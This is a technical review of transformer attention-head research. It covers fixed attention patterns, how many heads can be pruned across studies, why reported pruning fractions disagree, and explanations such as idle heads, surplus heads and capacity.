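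Two things help explain why such a rigid rule works. First, stacking layers extends the reach of a narrow window. You et al. cut the curves down to three tokens and lost only 0.2 BLEU on the small English-to-German dataset. With one head directed left and one right, each encoder layer then reaches two tokens either way, so five layers reach ten. Second, the model seems to rely more on its feed-forward networks when attention is fixed. In a four-layer English-to-Romanian model, removing them cut the score by 1.8 BLEU with learned self-attention and 3.2 with fixed self-attention.

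### When attention has to look something up

Cross-attention is harder to replace with a rule because the source and the translation differ in length and word order. Weiqiu You and colleagues scaled the position by the average length ratio, $\gamma$. English sentences in their Japanese data averaged 22.9 tokens and the Japanese ones 16.0, so $\gamma$ is 1.43, and the heads updating the tenth Japanese token centre on or next to the fourteenth English one. This rule fails whenever the next word to translate is elsewhere in the sentence. Fixing both cross-attention and self-attention left the models 4.7 to 10.3 BLEU below the ordinary ones, with the largest drop on English to Japanese. Cross-attention was also the type of attention most sensitive to pruning when Michel and colleagues pruned a trained model.

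They then put back one cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer, as the model's only learned head. This model scored 1.1 to 3.3 BLEU below the ordinary transformer. On the six smaller tasks, the head recovered between 66% and 84% of the BLEU lost by fixing cross-attention, but on the two large datasets it recovered only about 40%. So a translation model needs some learned cross-attention, and one head is not enough to match the full model when there is plenty of data.

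In models without cross-attention, self-attention has to do this kind of lookup too. On GLUE, where many tasks put two sentences into one input, Tay and colleagues tested learned attention patterns that stay the same for every input. Accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 91.2% on SST-2, which requires judging the sentiment of a single sentence, but from 76.9% to 59.2% on RTE, which requires comparing two sentences.

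Language models give a similar result. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models whose attention weights did not depend on the text. With two kinds of fixed pattern, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 79 and 85, against 38 for an ordinary model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 22.9% to about 1%. Keeping ordinary attention in every second layer brought both scores nearly back to normal. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) gave small models a list of up to 30 key-value pairs and asked for the value that went with one of the keys. A standard transformer was always right, while one with fixed random attention was right 11% of the time. The random version was slightly better at judging whether a review was positive.

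### Agreement, negation and word senses

BLEU can miss an error in one important word, so both teams used contrastive tests. These tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct translation than to a copy with one deliberate error.

When You and colleagues fixed all of their model's self-attention, its accuracy on subject-verb agreement in an English-to-German test set fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened as the subject and verb moved further apart. Raganato and colleagues found no such gap on the same test set when their model had its usual six decoder layers, even with the learned encoder heads masked, probably because they kept the decoder's self-attention learned. The decoder has usually written the subject by the time it writes the verb, and a learned head can attend to the subject at any distance.

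Negation produced larger differences. Accuracy at rejecting translations with a missing "nicht" ("not") fell from 94.0% to 91.4% with fixed self-attention and to 83.2% with all attention fixed. The models also got worse at rejecting "ein" ("a") where the reference had "kein" ("no"), from 91.4% to 88.3% and 79.9% respectively. They got better at rejecting "kein" where the reference had "ein", from 94.8% to 96.7% and 98.7%, as we'd expect if the fixed models favoured "ein" regardless of the source. The version with fixed self-attention had lost only 0.5 BLEU on this language pair, so the small BLEU drop hid errors that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

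The evidence that fixed attention patterns make models worse at choosing the right word sense is weaker than it looks. A German word such as "Schlange" can mean "snake" or "queue", and the clue to its meaning may be many words away. Raganato and colleagues tested their German-to-English models on ContraWSD, a set of such cases.

| Encoder | 1 decoder layer | 6 decoder layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 learned heads | 80.4% | 83.1% |
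| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 79.3% | 83.4% |
| 7 fixed, learned head masked | 76.1% | 81.6% |

They conclude that the learned head specialises in extracting meaning and plays a key role in choosing the right word sense. But they tested this by masking the head in a model that had trained with it, which also lowered BLEU by 4.05 points with one decoder layer and 0.78 with six. The drop in word-sense performance could be part of that general damage. They made the same argument about agreement, where masking the learned head also hurt the one-layer model. A more direct test would use a model trained with all eight heads fixed, but they did not test that model on word senses. Purely local attention in the encoder may well make some word senses harder to get right, but these results don't establish that.

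### Fixed patterns in a model trained without them

In both studies, the models trained with the fixed patterns from the start, so their other parts could learn to compensate. The good BLEU scores show that a translation model can manage with local self-attention, but not that the learned heads in an ordinary model only average neighbouring tokens.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested ordinary trained models, though not translation models. In BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, they replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts. They then trained only a small classifier on top of the frozen models. Scores on six tasks fell by 8% on average, and replacing only half of the heads usually made little difference. For RoBERTa-base, they also tried a generic local pattern that puts most weight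 on the current token and less on tokens further away.

| Attention weights | MNLI | Sentiment (SST-2) | Finding names | Grammaticality (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 91 | 92 | 47 |
| Each head's own average | 69 | 87 | 89 | 31 |
| Generic local pattern | 65 | 79 | 77 | 8 |
| Heads zeroed | 66 | 80 | 57 | 9 |

The local pattern helped with finding names, but on the other three tasks it did no better than switching the heads off. The Gaussians from You et al. might do somewhat better, since different heads attend in different directions. Still, a trained model seems to depend on each head's particular pattern, even where it doesn't need to adjust that pattern to each sentence.

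The timing of the replacement matters greatly. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of a language model's heads to their average patterns between 25% and 60% of the way through training, final perplexity rose by about 0.7%, but it rose by 8.2% when they did so after training had ended. They chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts. These heads gave 19% of their weight to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers, partly because the selection score favours heads that spread their attention widely.

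## Why do the reported fractions differ so much?

Published figures for the share of attention heads that can be pruned range from 20% to 94%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different heads, accepted different drops in performance, and only some trained the model further. *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) extended the comparison to two relatives of BERT by applying the gradient score to RoBERTa-large, which has 384 heads, and ALBERT-base, which reuses the same 12 heads in every layer.

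| Study | Model | Heads counted | Choice of heads | Further training | Loss | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | Transformer-big | all 288 | gradient score | no | not noticeable | 20% |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT, on MNLI | all 144 | gradient score | no | not noticeable | 40% |
| Kim and colleagues | Five languages to English | 96 encoder | confidence | no | little BLEU | 30% |
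| Chiang and Chen | RoBERTa-large | all 384 | gradient score | no | under 10% of score | over 50% |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL | all 1,200 | learned switches | no | none (perplexity improved) | 61% |
| Voita and colleagues | English to Russian | all 144 | gates | yes | 0.24 BLEU | 60% |
| Voita and colleagues | English to Russian | 48 encoder | gates | yes | 0.15 BLEU | 79% |
| Budhraja and colleagues | English to Russian | all 144 | random | yes | 0.15 BLEU | 60% |
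| Behnke and Heafield | English to German | all 144 | gates | yes | 2.0 BLEU | 53% |
| Behnke and Heafield | Turkish to English | all 144 | confidence | yes | 0.1 BLEU | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, on MNLI | all 144 | learned scores | yes | about 5 points | 92% |
| Li and colleagues | German to English | all 72 | learned scores | yes | 4.2 BLEU | 94% |

### A percentage of what?

The same pruned model can yield very different percentages, depending on what is counted. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder self-attention heads, or 79%. They kept the model's other 96 heads, so it lost 26% of its 144 heads overall. The removed heads held about 5 million of the model's 65 million weights, or 8%.

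Behnke and Heafield removed 36 of 48 encoder heads from a small English-to-German model and lost 0.2 BLEU. That is 75% of the encoder's heads but 64% of all heads in the model, because its simplified decoder has only eight.

The fraction pruned also depends on how many heads the model starts with. Their Turkish-to-English model was a transformer-big, which normally has 16 heads per attention layer, but they started with 8 to save time. They ended with 40 heads, which is 72% fewer than the 144 they started with and 86% fewer than the usual 288. A separate English-to-German test suggested that the other 144 were unnecessary. They trained transformer-big models from scratch with different numbers of heads, all of the usual size. The models averaged 30.1 BLEU with 16 heads per layer, 30.4 with 8, 29.8 with 4 and 29.5 with 2. Training with one eighth of the usual heads, without any pruning, therefore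 lowered the score by 0.6 BLEU.

ALBERT's layers share parameters, so masking one head removes it from all 12 layers at once. Chiang and Chen found that ALBERT's scores fell faster than RoBERTa's, especially on MNLI and CoLA, and suggested that a model with 12 heads has few it can lose. But they saw the same in a larger ALBERT with 64 heads, so the sharing between layers may matter more.

### How much loss is acceptable?

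RoBERTa kept over 90% of its score on all four tasks with more than half of its heads removed, but this criterion allows a much larger loss than the one used for BERT's 40%. Ninety percent of BERT's 84.4% accuracy on MNLI would be 76%. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, BERT's accuracy fell by one point with 42% of its heads removed and reached 76% with about 70% removed.

The formula for scoring heads also affects the result. Michel and colleagues divided each head's score by the norm of its layer's scores. Chiang and Chen found that dividing by the sum instead let RoBERTa keep more of its performance at the same level of pruning. In a layer of 16 equally important heads, each head gets 0.25 when divided by the norm and 0.06 when divided by the sum, while a head that dominates its layer gets nearly 1 either way. Using the sum therefore removes heads sooner from layers where importance is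 evenly spread.

The 94% figure for translation comes from accepting the largest loss in BLEU. Li and colleagues kept 4 of 72 heads and lost 4.2 points, a drop that readers of the translations would notice.

### How much does further training add?

Li and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tested several methods on the same models and data. In their own method, the user sets the number of heads to keep, $K$, and each head has a learned score. During training, the method adds random noise to the scores and selects the $K$ highest. This selection is soft at first, with gates between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust the scores, and it gradually hardens until exactly $K$ heads are on.

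When BERT's weights trained along with the scores, the model still reached about 80% on MNLI with 12 heads. The gradient method, without further training, fell to 80% with about 52 heads left. At equal accuracy, the share of heads removed therefore rises from about 64% to 92%. Longer training does not explain the difference, since both models had three passes through the data and the gradient method used a fourth to compute its scores. With $K$ at 12, the choice of heads stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the training improved the remaining model.

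The gated method did about as well as theirs until fewer than a sixth of the heads were left, but its penalty coefficient $\lambda$ had an erratic effect on how many heads survived. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11, while other increases sometimes left more heads open. However small they made $\lambda$, no more than 117 heads survived. They had to add or remove a few heads by hand to reach the numbers they wanted to compare.

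### A rerun that failed

Behnke and Heafield had much less success with gates than Voita and colleagues, although they used the same code and training scripts. Their unpruned transformer-base averaged 30.3 BLEU over three English-to-German test sets, a reasonable score. They then added gates to all the heads and trained for as long again. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the model lost 22% of its heads and 0.3 BLEU. At 0.10 it lost 53% and 2.0 BLEU, and at 0.15 it lost 67% and 4.3 BLEU. Changing the learning rate and its schedule did not help.

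| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English to Russian | English to German |
| Training sentence pairs | 2.5 million | 4.56 million |
| Subword vocabulary | about 32,000 | 36,000 |
| Source tokens per update | about 16,000 | not reported |
| BLEU lost with about half the heads gone | none (48% removed) | 2.0 (53% removed) |
| BLEU lost with more gone | 0.5 (75% removed) | 4.3 (67% removed) |

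The studies used different language pairs, but German is unlikely to be the reason their fractions differ. Budhraja and colleagues removed 60% of the heads at random from an English-to-German transformer-base, trained it further, and lost only 0.07 BLEU. Voita and colleagues also trained an English-to-German model but published pruning results only for English to Russian.

Kim and colleagues also found little sign that languages need different heads, at least within one model. Nearly the same heads were important for all five source languages, including French and Korean. The researchers could remove about 30% of the cross-attention heads without retraining, the same share as in the encoder. There were a few exceptions, such as one cross-attention head whose masking raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean but lowered it by up to 0.5 for the other languages.

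The random-pruning result also makes the choice of heads an unlikely explanation. If removing a random 60% of heads barely hurts performance, then removing even a badly chosen 53% should not lower BLEU by 2 points after retraining. It seems more likely that something in the gated training damaged the rest of the model.

Batch size is one possible explanation. Voita and colleagues warn that a transformer's quality depends heavily on it. Their example settings process 4,000 tokens per graphics card, so anyone with fewer than four cards must combine several batches per update to match the original 16,000 tokens. Smaller batches would add noise to a procedure that already changes the gates at random. But this is a guess, and the unpruned model trained well enough. The rerun also had nearly twice as much training data, which might lead a model to use more of its heads, though hardly to this extent.

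The failure remains unexplained. To narrow down the cause, one could fix the surviving heads' gates open and the others shut, then continue training without the penalty. The released code has a setting for this. If BLEU recovered, that would mean the random gates or the penalty had caused the failure, not the missing heads.

### Pruning early in training

Behnke and Heafield then developed a method that removes heads before the model has finished learning. They adapted it from work on the lottery ticket hypothesis. For Turkish to English, it went as follows:

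1. Train the full model for 12,000 updates and save a checkpoint.
2. Train for 8,000 more updates and measure every head's confidence.
3. Remove the 8 least confident heads and return all remaining weights to the checkpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough heads are gone, then train the model to the end.

The training data consisted of about 200,000 human-translated sentence pairs and 800,000 pairs in which a machine had written the Turkish side. These are the average changes over three test sets:

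| Heads removed | 50% | 56% | 61% | 67% | 72% | 78% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in BLEU | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

In their abstract, Behnke and Heafield round the 72% up to "three-quarters". The next step, to 78%, cost 0.6 BLEU.

The 40 heads left after 72% were pruned were distributed very differently from those left by gated pruning. There were 23 in the encoder, 10 in cross-attention and 7 in decoder self-attention, whereas gated pruning had removed encoder heads first and kept cross-attention heads longest. Choosing heads by confidence probably explains much of this difference, because the method compares all heads on one scale and Kim and colleagues found that confidence is not the best guide for pruning cross-attention. Yet the Turkish model did well even with no cross-attention heads in its first decoder layer, which is further evidence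 that a model can adapt to quite different selections of heads.

Behnke and Heafield tested whether the surviving weights mattered or only the number of heads in each layer. They used their small English-to-German model, a "student" trained on a larger model's translations. As a control for each pruned student, they trained another with the same layout but new random weights. The changes are relative to the full student's 37.2 BLEU.

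| Encoder heads removed | 56% | 63% | 69% | 75% | 81% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned early | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Same layout, new weights | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The pruned students were always better, by 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU. The paper says this gap widens as more heads are removed, but it peaks at 75% and is back to 0.2 at 88%. The paper attributes the advantage to lucky starting weights, in line with the lottery ticket hypothesis. But the pruned students restarted from a checkpoint that had already trained for 25,000 updates with all its heads, not from their original random weights, and that earlier training could account for the gap. To show that confidence had picked the right heads, the experiment would also have needed students that restarted from the same checkpoint with randomly chosen heads.

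The Turkish model ran 1.5 times as fast with 72% of its heads removed, but pruning made training longer. A student model with 81% of its encoder heads removed took 620,000 updates in total, compared with 475,000 for the full one. In *Structural pruning for speed in neural machine translation*, Behnke (2022) judges the method successful but objects to the extra training, and turns to methods that prune within a single training run.

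### Dispensable for which test?

The share of heads that can be pruned depends on the test, even when the model, method and tolerance are fixed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained on-off switches for the heads of three frozen language models, once to preserve prediction of Wikipedia text and once to preserve performance on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

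| Model | Heads | Removed, Wikipedia | Removed, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 61% | 47% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 39% | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 37% | 24% |

Perplexity improved in all three models on Wikipedia, and accuracy on LAMBADA stayed within about half a point of the original. The selected heads also differed between the two tests. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't report how the models pruned for one test did on the other.

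The choice of measure matters even more when the task is reciting training data. Given the first 32 tokens, the intact GPT-2-XL could recite the next 32 word for word for 5,540 passages. With 729 heads switched off, it could do so for only 473, a drop of 91.5%, even though its perplexity on Wikipedia text had improved. The drop was 77% when the prompt and the continuation were each 50 tokens long.

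Word-for-word recall is a very strict test, however, since one changed token counts as a failure. Suppose the pruned model repeats each of the 32 tokens correctly with probability 0.926, independently of the others. It would then complete

$$0.926^{32} \approx 0.085$$

of the passages, which is the share that survived. The intact model also completed every passage by definition, because that is how Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose them, so any disturbance could only lower the count. Switching off 729 heads at random left 330 passages, but it also ruined the model's predictions in general. (They give identical random counts for the LAMBADA experiment, which removed 171 fewer heads, so one set is probably a copying error.)

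Some evidence suggests that pruning had a more specific effect. On memorised passages, the gap between the model's most likely next token and the second most likely fell from 7.68 logits to 3.86 after pruning. On other passages, it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. The removed heads may have contributed much of the model's unusual confidence on memorised passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe this evidence as correlational.

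### Figures that change in citation

A percentage given without its denominator and tolerance is easy to misquote. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a January 2026 survey, credits the 2019 papers with several results they do not contain.

| Survey | Original |
|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues showed that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads are removable with minimal loss | About 40% on MNLI and up to 60% on SST-2 |
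| Voita and colleagues kept 92% of performance with 17% of the heads | 98% of the BLEU score with 18% of the heads |
| They removed 79% of the model for 0.15 BLEU | 79% of the encoder's self-attention heads, about 8% of the model's weights |
| They removed each of 48 heads in turn, and 17 caused substantial drops, 13 moderate and 18 minimal | No such experiment |

Some of these figures seem to be real numbers attached to the wrong quantities. The survey's figure of 92% of performance with 17% of heads may combine two results from Voita and colleagues, though there is no way to be sure. They examined an encoder with 17 of its 48 heads left, which is 35%, and they removed 92% of the encoder heads from the subtitle model. The survey also describes the pruning as repeatedly removing the head with the smallest measured effect, which is closer to what Michel and colleagues did.

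Voita and colleagues found that positional heads were largely the ones with the highest relevance and were among the last to be pruned. The survey's most misleading error is to report nearly the opposite, that they found positional heads to be among the least important.

Careful papers also make subtler errors about these experiments. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite both 2019 papers as evidence that many heads can be zeroed at inference time without harm, but Voita and colleagues trained their models while the gates closed. Behnke and Heafield removed 67% of the heads from a Turkish model with no loss, and they contrast this with Michel and colleagues' German-to-English model, which kept only 85 to 90% of its BLEU score with 40% removed. They describe the earlier experiment as pruning during training and credit their better result to better pruning practice and a better way of choosing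 heads. But Michel and colleagues pruned snapshots from different points in training and tested each one immediately, whereas Behnke and Heafield trained their model to convergence after removing the heads.

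## Why would a trained model have heads it can do without?

A model may be able to do without a head because the head is idle, because another head does the same thing, because the model needed it only during training, or because the benchmark does not test what it contributes. Researchers have evidence for each explanation, and the explanations lead to different predictions. For example, an idle head adds almost nothing to the token vectors, while a duplicate head adds a lot that another head also supplies.

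### Idle heads

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant to it. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) suggested in *What Does BERT Look At?* that BERT's heads then attend to the separator marker, which receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, but for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 upwards, slightly changing the attention to the separator hardly affects BERT's pre-training loss, so it barely changes the model's output.

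This evidence shows that some heads are idle for some tokens, which doesn't make them removable. The layer 8 head is still active whenever a sentence contains a direct object. The evidence also comes from BERT before fine-tuning, whereas the pruning studies used fine-tuned models. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), the separator and the marker at the start of the input both get a lot of attention after fine-tuning, depending on the task.

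Language models show a similar pattern, except that the attention usually goes to the first token of the text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced it in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on strings of characters in which the next character usually depends only on the current one. After a "t", an "e" or a space, though, the next character is a copy of the one before that trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers and to the start marker everywhere else. The marker's value vector was very short, so the head added little when there was nothing to copy. The pattern disappeared when they replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the attention weights to add up to 1. This is good evidence that the constraint causes the pattern, at least in this small model.

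They found a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves the same way. It is idle on Wikipedia text but active on computer code, and zeroing it matters only when it is active.

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) chose which heads to prune by scoring each on the average attention weight it gives the first token on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing any one of the high-scoring heads had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, and most of these heads were in the upper layers. They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without further training. With an eighth of the heads gone, the average over eight multiple-choice tests fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a quarter gone, it fell by 2.2 to 4.7 points in four models. Perplexity worsened more sharply, rising from 7.71 to 20.55 in Llama-3.1-8B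 with a quarter of the heads removed.

Heads with this sign can often be removed, but so can many heads without it. In the early layers of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, heads had low scores, yet removing one did little harm. In Llama's early layers, removing heads sometimes lowered accuracy even though their scores were fairly high.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared first-token attention with eleven other signs that a head is inactive, using 14 language models. They zeroed the heads that passed a threshold on each input, then looked for the largest share they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

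| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The most reliable sign of an idle head was a short output vector compared with those of other heads in the same layer. Attention to the first token did worst as a sign on the OLMo-2 models. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as idle on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to count heads that gave the first token as little as 8% of their attention. This suggests that few heads in that model idle in the way Guo and colleagues describe, which would explain the poor result.

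The 12% average is slightly inflated because the best sign of idleness for each model was chosen using the same benchmark. It also isn't the share of heads that could be deleted permanently, since a different set is removed for each input. Even so, it is well below the 40% of heads that could be removed from BERT on MNLI. The models and tolerances differ, but idleness probably accounts for only part of what can be pruned. A short output also shows only that a head has little effect, not how training made it that way.

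### More heads than features

A model may have more heads than patterns to detect. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a simple task with a known number of patterns. The input is a sequence of $L$ vectors $X_1, \dots, X_L$, all random noise except one, which also contains a signal. The signal is a mixture of $F$ fixed directions, called features, and the proportions change from one sequence to the next. The model has to output the vector that contains the signal.

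It has $H$ heads. Each has one learned vector $k_h$ that it compares with every token, and the model averages the heads' results:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha^h_\ell X_\ell, \qquad \alpha^h_\ell = \frac{e^{k_h\cdot X_\ell}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{k_h\cdot X_{\ell'}}}$$

If the signal has an average direction, all the heads learn it first. They then separate, learning the remaining features in order of strength. After training, Sagitova and colleagues removed heads one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, and rescaled the output to make up for the missing heads. With $H$ heads and $F$ features, they could remove about $H - F$ heads before the error rose much, which would be about five for eight heads and three features.

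Surplus heads do harm in this model, because a head that doesn't match the current signal still has to attend to something, and the other tokens are all noise. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads, one tuned to a signal and the other to its exact opposite. When the signal appears, the matching head puts all its weight on the signal token, and the other spreads its weight evenly over the four noise tokens. Averaging the two heads gives the signal token a weight of only 0.5 and each noise token 0.125.

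One remedy is to add a constant to the denominator:

$$\alpha^h_\ell = \frac{v\,e^{k_h\cdot X_\ell}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{\ell'} e^{k_h\cdot X_{\ell'}}}$$

If none of a head's scores is high, $e^{b_h}$ dominates and all the head's weights fall towards zero. The mismatched head in the example then switches off, and with $v = 2$ the right token gets its full weight of 1. Sagitova and colleagues also tested a version that divides each head's weights by a total over all heads, so that high scores in one head lower the weights in the others. With enough heads, this version came close to the lowest achievable error.

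Both alternatives depend more heavily than ordinary softmax on the heads they need. When Sagitova and colleagues removed more than $H - F$ heads, error rose faster with the alternatives and varied more between runs. With ordinary softmax, each head learns a mixture of several features, so the remaining heads can partly compensate for a removed one.

The $H - F$ rule is hard to test on a real transformer because nobody knows how many features the transformer needs. The model behind the rule also has only one layer and no residual connection. Still, the rule fits the transformer-big models that Behnke and Heafield trained from scratch, which scored no higher with 16 heads per layer than with 8. The prediction that surplus heads add noise is less certain. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads are practically harmless in a different theoretical model, where attention must infer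 a linear rule from examples.

### Why build so many heads?

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a reason not to use fewer, wider heads even if a model needs only a few. He asks how many relations between tokens a layer can store for a given total key width, meaning the number of heads times the width of each head's keys. In the basic task, each of $m$ items has one correct partner, and the layer has to find an item's partner among the items in the input.

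The difficulty is that the token vectors have only $d$ numbers, far fewer than $m$, so they overlap. When a head compares one item with another, it also picks up traces of the other items it handles. In Adler's construction, a head responsible for $B$ items needs a key width of about

$$d_k \gtrsim c\left(\frac{B}{d}\right)^2 \log m$$

for the right partner to stand out, where $c$ is a constant. A single head has to handle all $m$ items and so needs a total width proportional to $(m/d)^2 \log m$. If $m/d$ heads handle $d$ items each, every head needs only about $\log m$, and the total is proportional to $(m/d)\log m$. With 512 items and vectors of 64 numbers, the single head needs roughly eight times the total width. This applies to Adler's way of building the head, and he notes that he hasn't ruled out better single-head designs.

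His experiments match the theory. When he trained small attention layers on the task, the minimum total width was close to $1.19\, m \log m / d$. He also trained a full transformer layer with GPT-2's token vectors on a lookup task that never requires attending to two places at once. Layers with several heads reached nearly perfect accuracy at a total width of 512. With a single head, some runs failed completely and the others stalled at around 81% accuracy.

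Splitting a model's attention width among too many heads can make it perform worse. At a total width of 64, eight heads of width 8 did worse than fewer, wider heads. In the 2017 comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, the model with the most and narrowest heads also lost some quality.

Adler suggests that heads can be pruned because trained models have more capacity than they need for the relations they use heavily, and because storing an important relation in several heads may reduce noise. Both suggestions are plausible, but he didn't test either by pruning. A model close to its capacity should be hard to prune, because each head would hold relations stored nowhere else.

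### Needed early in training

Michel and colleagues tested when heads become dispensable during training. They trained a small German-to-English model with 8 heads per attention layer and ran their pruning loop after every epoch, without retraining the pruned versions. They expressed each pruned model's BLEU score as a share of the unpruned model's score at the same epoch.

When heads were removed after the first or second epoch, the model's score fell in proportion to the number removed. From epoch 10 onwards, up to 40% of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90% of its score. For a model scoring 30 BLEU, that would still be a noticeable drop of 3 to 4.5 points.

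Michel and colleagues conclude that the important heads are determined early in training, though not immediately. A loss in proportion to the number of heads pruned could also mean that the gradient score isn't yet a good measure of how heads differ. The result fits the theory of Sagitova and colleagues reasonably well, since heads that have all learned the same thing would contribute equal shares. Sagitova and colleagues rescale the output after pruning and Michel and colleagues don't, which would explain why removing near-identical heads hurt the translation model.

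The experiment shows when the change happens but not why. Guo and colleagues propose one mechanism for language models. As a head attends more to the start marker, the marker's value vector shrinks, which in turn makes the head attend to the marker even more. They saw signs of this cycle during the training of OLMo-7B. The cycle could keep a head idle if it is already idle on much of its training text.

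Extra heads may also make learning more reliable. Some of Adler's single-head runs on the GPT-2 task failed completely, but none of the multi-head runs did. This may partly explain why Voita and colleagues' pruned models beat models that started with few heads.

### Tests that don't need the heads

A head may look dispensable because the benchmark contains no text that requires it. The clearest case is the Llama 2 head that is idle on Wikipedia, which would look useless in a test that used only encyclopedia text. Removing single heads from Michel and colleagues' English-to-French model changed BLEU much more on Reddit comments than on news. Removing them from BERT showed no such difference between the two halves of the MNLI validation data.

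Sok and colleagues tested the same pruned models on several kinds of task. These are the models' scores, in percent, before and after removing an eighth of their heads.

| Task | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8 → 64.1 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| Trivia questions | 60.5 → 58.8 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
| Programming | 34.8 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
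| School mathematics | 39.2 → 26.3 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its mathematics score, although all three models seem to have lost nothing important when judged on multiple choice alone. The pruned GPT-2-XL had similarly lost most of its ability to recite training data.

If heads seemed dispensable only because the tests were easy, every head would matter on some kind of text, but nobody has tested enough kinds of text to know whether each one does.

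### Which explanations fit together?

Idle heads and surplus heads may often be the same heads. A token whose value vector is zero adds its exponentiated score to softmax's denominator and nothing to the head's output, as $e^{b_h}$ does in the modified formula. Guo and colleagues also found that a head's score for the start marker is nearly the same whichever token is attending, much like the constant $b_h$. Language models may therefore have learned a way to turn heads off, which ordinary softmax lacks. Their surplus heads would then add little to the output, rather than adding noise. This is compatible with the easy-test explanation, since a head can be idle on one benchmark and active on another.

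Translation models recovered after losing a random 60% of their heads. Inactive heads can't explain this, because a random choice removes active heads too. Better explanations are that some heads duplicate others and that the remaining heads can learn new functions. Measuring the length of each head's output should distinguish inactive heads from duplicates, but the 2019 studies didn't do that, so the proportion of each in their models is unknown.

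BERT needs far fewer heads to reach the same accuracy when its weights are trained during pruning, and a fixed number of features doesn't explain this. It also doesn't explain why BERT's rejected components could relearn some tasks almost as well as the selected ones, unless the rejected components held copies of the same features or could learn them.

An easy test can't by itself determine which heads a model can do without. When BERT was fine-tuned more than once on the same task, many of the heads that survived pruning differed from run to run.
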